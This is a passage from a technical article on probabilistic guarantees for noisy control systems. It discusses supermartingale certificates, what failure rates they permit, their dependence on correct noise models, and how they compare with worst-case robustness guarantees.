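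These regions include every state with a guaranteed probability above zero, so plotting them makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. With the quadratic function, a 90% guarantee requires V(x₀) to be at most c/10, and the ellipse of states that meet this condition has a tenth of the area of the full region.

Noise can help a system converge. Su and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories with noise from a state outside the noise-free system's region of attraction, and more than 10% of them converged.

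### What an operator can rely on

For a fleet that starts up 10,000 times a day, a guarantee of 99.9999% means at most one failure every 100 days on average. The 92.1% guarantee from 2022 would allow up to 790 failures a day on average. The guarantee holds separately for every starting state in the certified set, whereas the bounds that Rickard and colleagues derived from recorded trajectories allow a small share of starting states to fail every time.

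However, the guarantee depends on the noise distribution being right. If the robot's wheels slip with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, V = 3^(x−1) rises on average and the proof no longer applies. The true risk of falling down the stairs is then 0.83%, twice the supposed maximum. The proof also assumes that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise. If slips come in runs because part of the floor is icy, five in a row are much more likely than if slips were independent. The engineer could add the condition of the floor to the state, but each extra variable makes the check harder.

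The proof by Žikelić and colleagues also assumes that the next state is always inside the region the verifier covers. If noise could carry the system out of that region, the engineer would have to count everything outside it as unsafe. The proof covers reaching the goal but not staying there. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) adds a condition for staying, in continuous time. V has to keep falling on average inside the goal until it is below some level a, and every state with V up to a higher level b has to be in the goal. Once V is down to a, the system stays in the goal forever with probability at least 1 − a/b.

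A guarantee against worst-case disturbances requires only a limit on their size, not their probabilities, and it holds even when an opponent chooses them. A supermartingale gives no such protection. The difference matters in practice, since the ordinary docking controller of Wang and colleagues coped with random disturbances but often failed under smaller ones chosen by an attack. However, worst-case reasoning can't prove anything useful about the robot on the slippery floor, and Neustroev and colleagues point out that it can be unreasonably conservative because it may count trajectories that have probability zero.

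Most real machines are subject to random noise, and their models are slightly wrong. The Lipschitz shortcut for model errors also works when V falls only on average, and guarantees tolerance of errors up to ε/L_V. But L_V is very large for guarantees that hold with high probability, so this tolerance is very small. Badings and colleagues leave errors in the dynamics to future work.
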